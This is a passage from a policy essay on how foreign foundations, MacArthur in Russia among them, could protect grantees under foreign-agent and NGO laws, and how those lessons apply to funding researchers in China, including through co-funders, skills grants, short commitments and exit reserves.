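*Foreign funders could look for domestic co-funders.* MacArthur's last grant to the PIR Center paid for salaries and office space. A Russian co-funder would have softened the loss of that money but would not have kept the center off the foreign-agent register, because the law set no minimum amount of foreign funding. Private Russian donors were not safe either, as the Dynasty Foundation's closure showed. In China the co-funder would often be the state. Shanghai's Lin-gang zone reimburses half the cost of some events, up to 2 million yuan for global ones, and this can include temporary activities by foreign NGOs that are still setting up an office, according to Morgan Lewis. A public co-funder makes an event easier to defend, but it will also want a say in the programme.

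*Funders could pay for skills rather than offices.* MacArthur supported a Moscow centre that taught young physicists how to verify disarmament, and the people who took the course kept those skills after the grants ended. More grants like this would have preserved more Russian expertise than money for rent did. They would not have protected anyone from prosecution, and trained people eventually leave a field that has no jobs. Chinese universities and companies do have jobs for AI researchers, so paying for training should work better there than it did in Russia.

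*Short commitments.* Morgan Lewis recommends temporary filings as a relatively low-risk "bridge" for an NGO that wants to build a record with a possible sponsor before it opens an office. Short commitments make sense for the foundation, but they would have changed little for a Russian grantee. MacArthur's grants were already fairly short, and short grants make it harder to keep good staff. A grantee also remains exposed after a grant ends, because officials can ask about past funding. The Moscow Times' *Justice Ministry Warns NGO Over Foreign Funding* reports that in late 2012, weeks after the foreign-agent law took effect, Russia's Justice Ministry demanded that an anti-drug group in Saratov account for all the foreign money it had received the year before.

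*Recipients should judge the risk.* A researcher in Beijing knows which official will read the filing and which words will alarm him. In Russia, MacArthur's leaders asked Lyudmila Alexeyeva of the Moscow Helsinki Group for advice, but only a few months before the foundation left Russia. If donors had asked every grantee in 2012 and offered to cancel grants without penalty, some might have given up the money early to avoid the foreign-agent register. Others, like the PIR Center, would probably have kept it and been right for several years. But a recipient who needs the salary has a reason to play down the danger, so a foundation should also ask the colleague who signs the university's form, who may gain nothing from the grant.

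*An exit plan agreed at the start* would have helped Russian grantees more than any of the other precautions. MacArthur left early enough to close its grants lawfully, but its grantees had little time to find other money. A reserve for each grantee, paid out while payments were still legal, would have covered a few months of salaries.

For a $300,000 grant in China, the foundation could set aside $30,000 for this purpose and include it in the budget the university files. The agreement should say who keeps unspent money if the police stop the project, and who writes the final report to the police. It should also let the Chinese partner end the project without giving a reason, because one under pressure from officials may not be free to explain.
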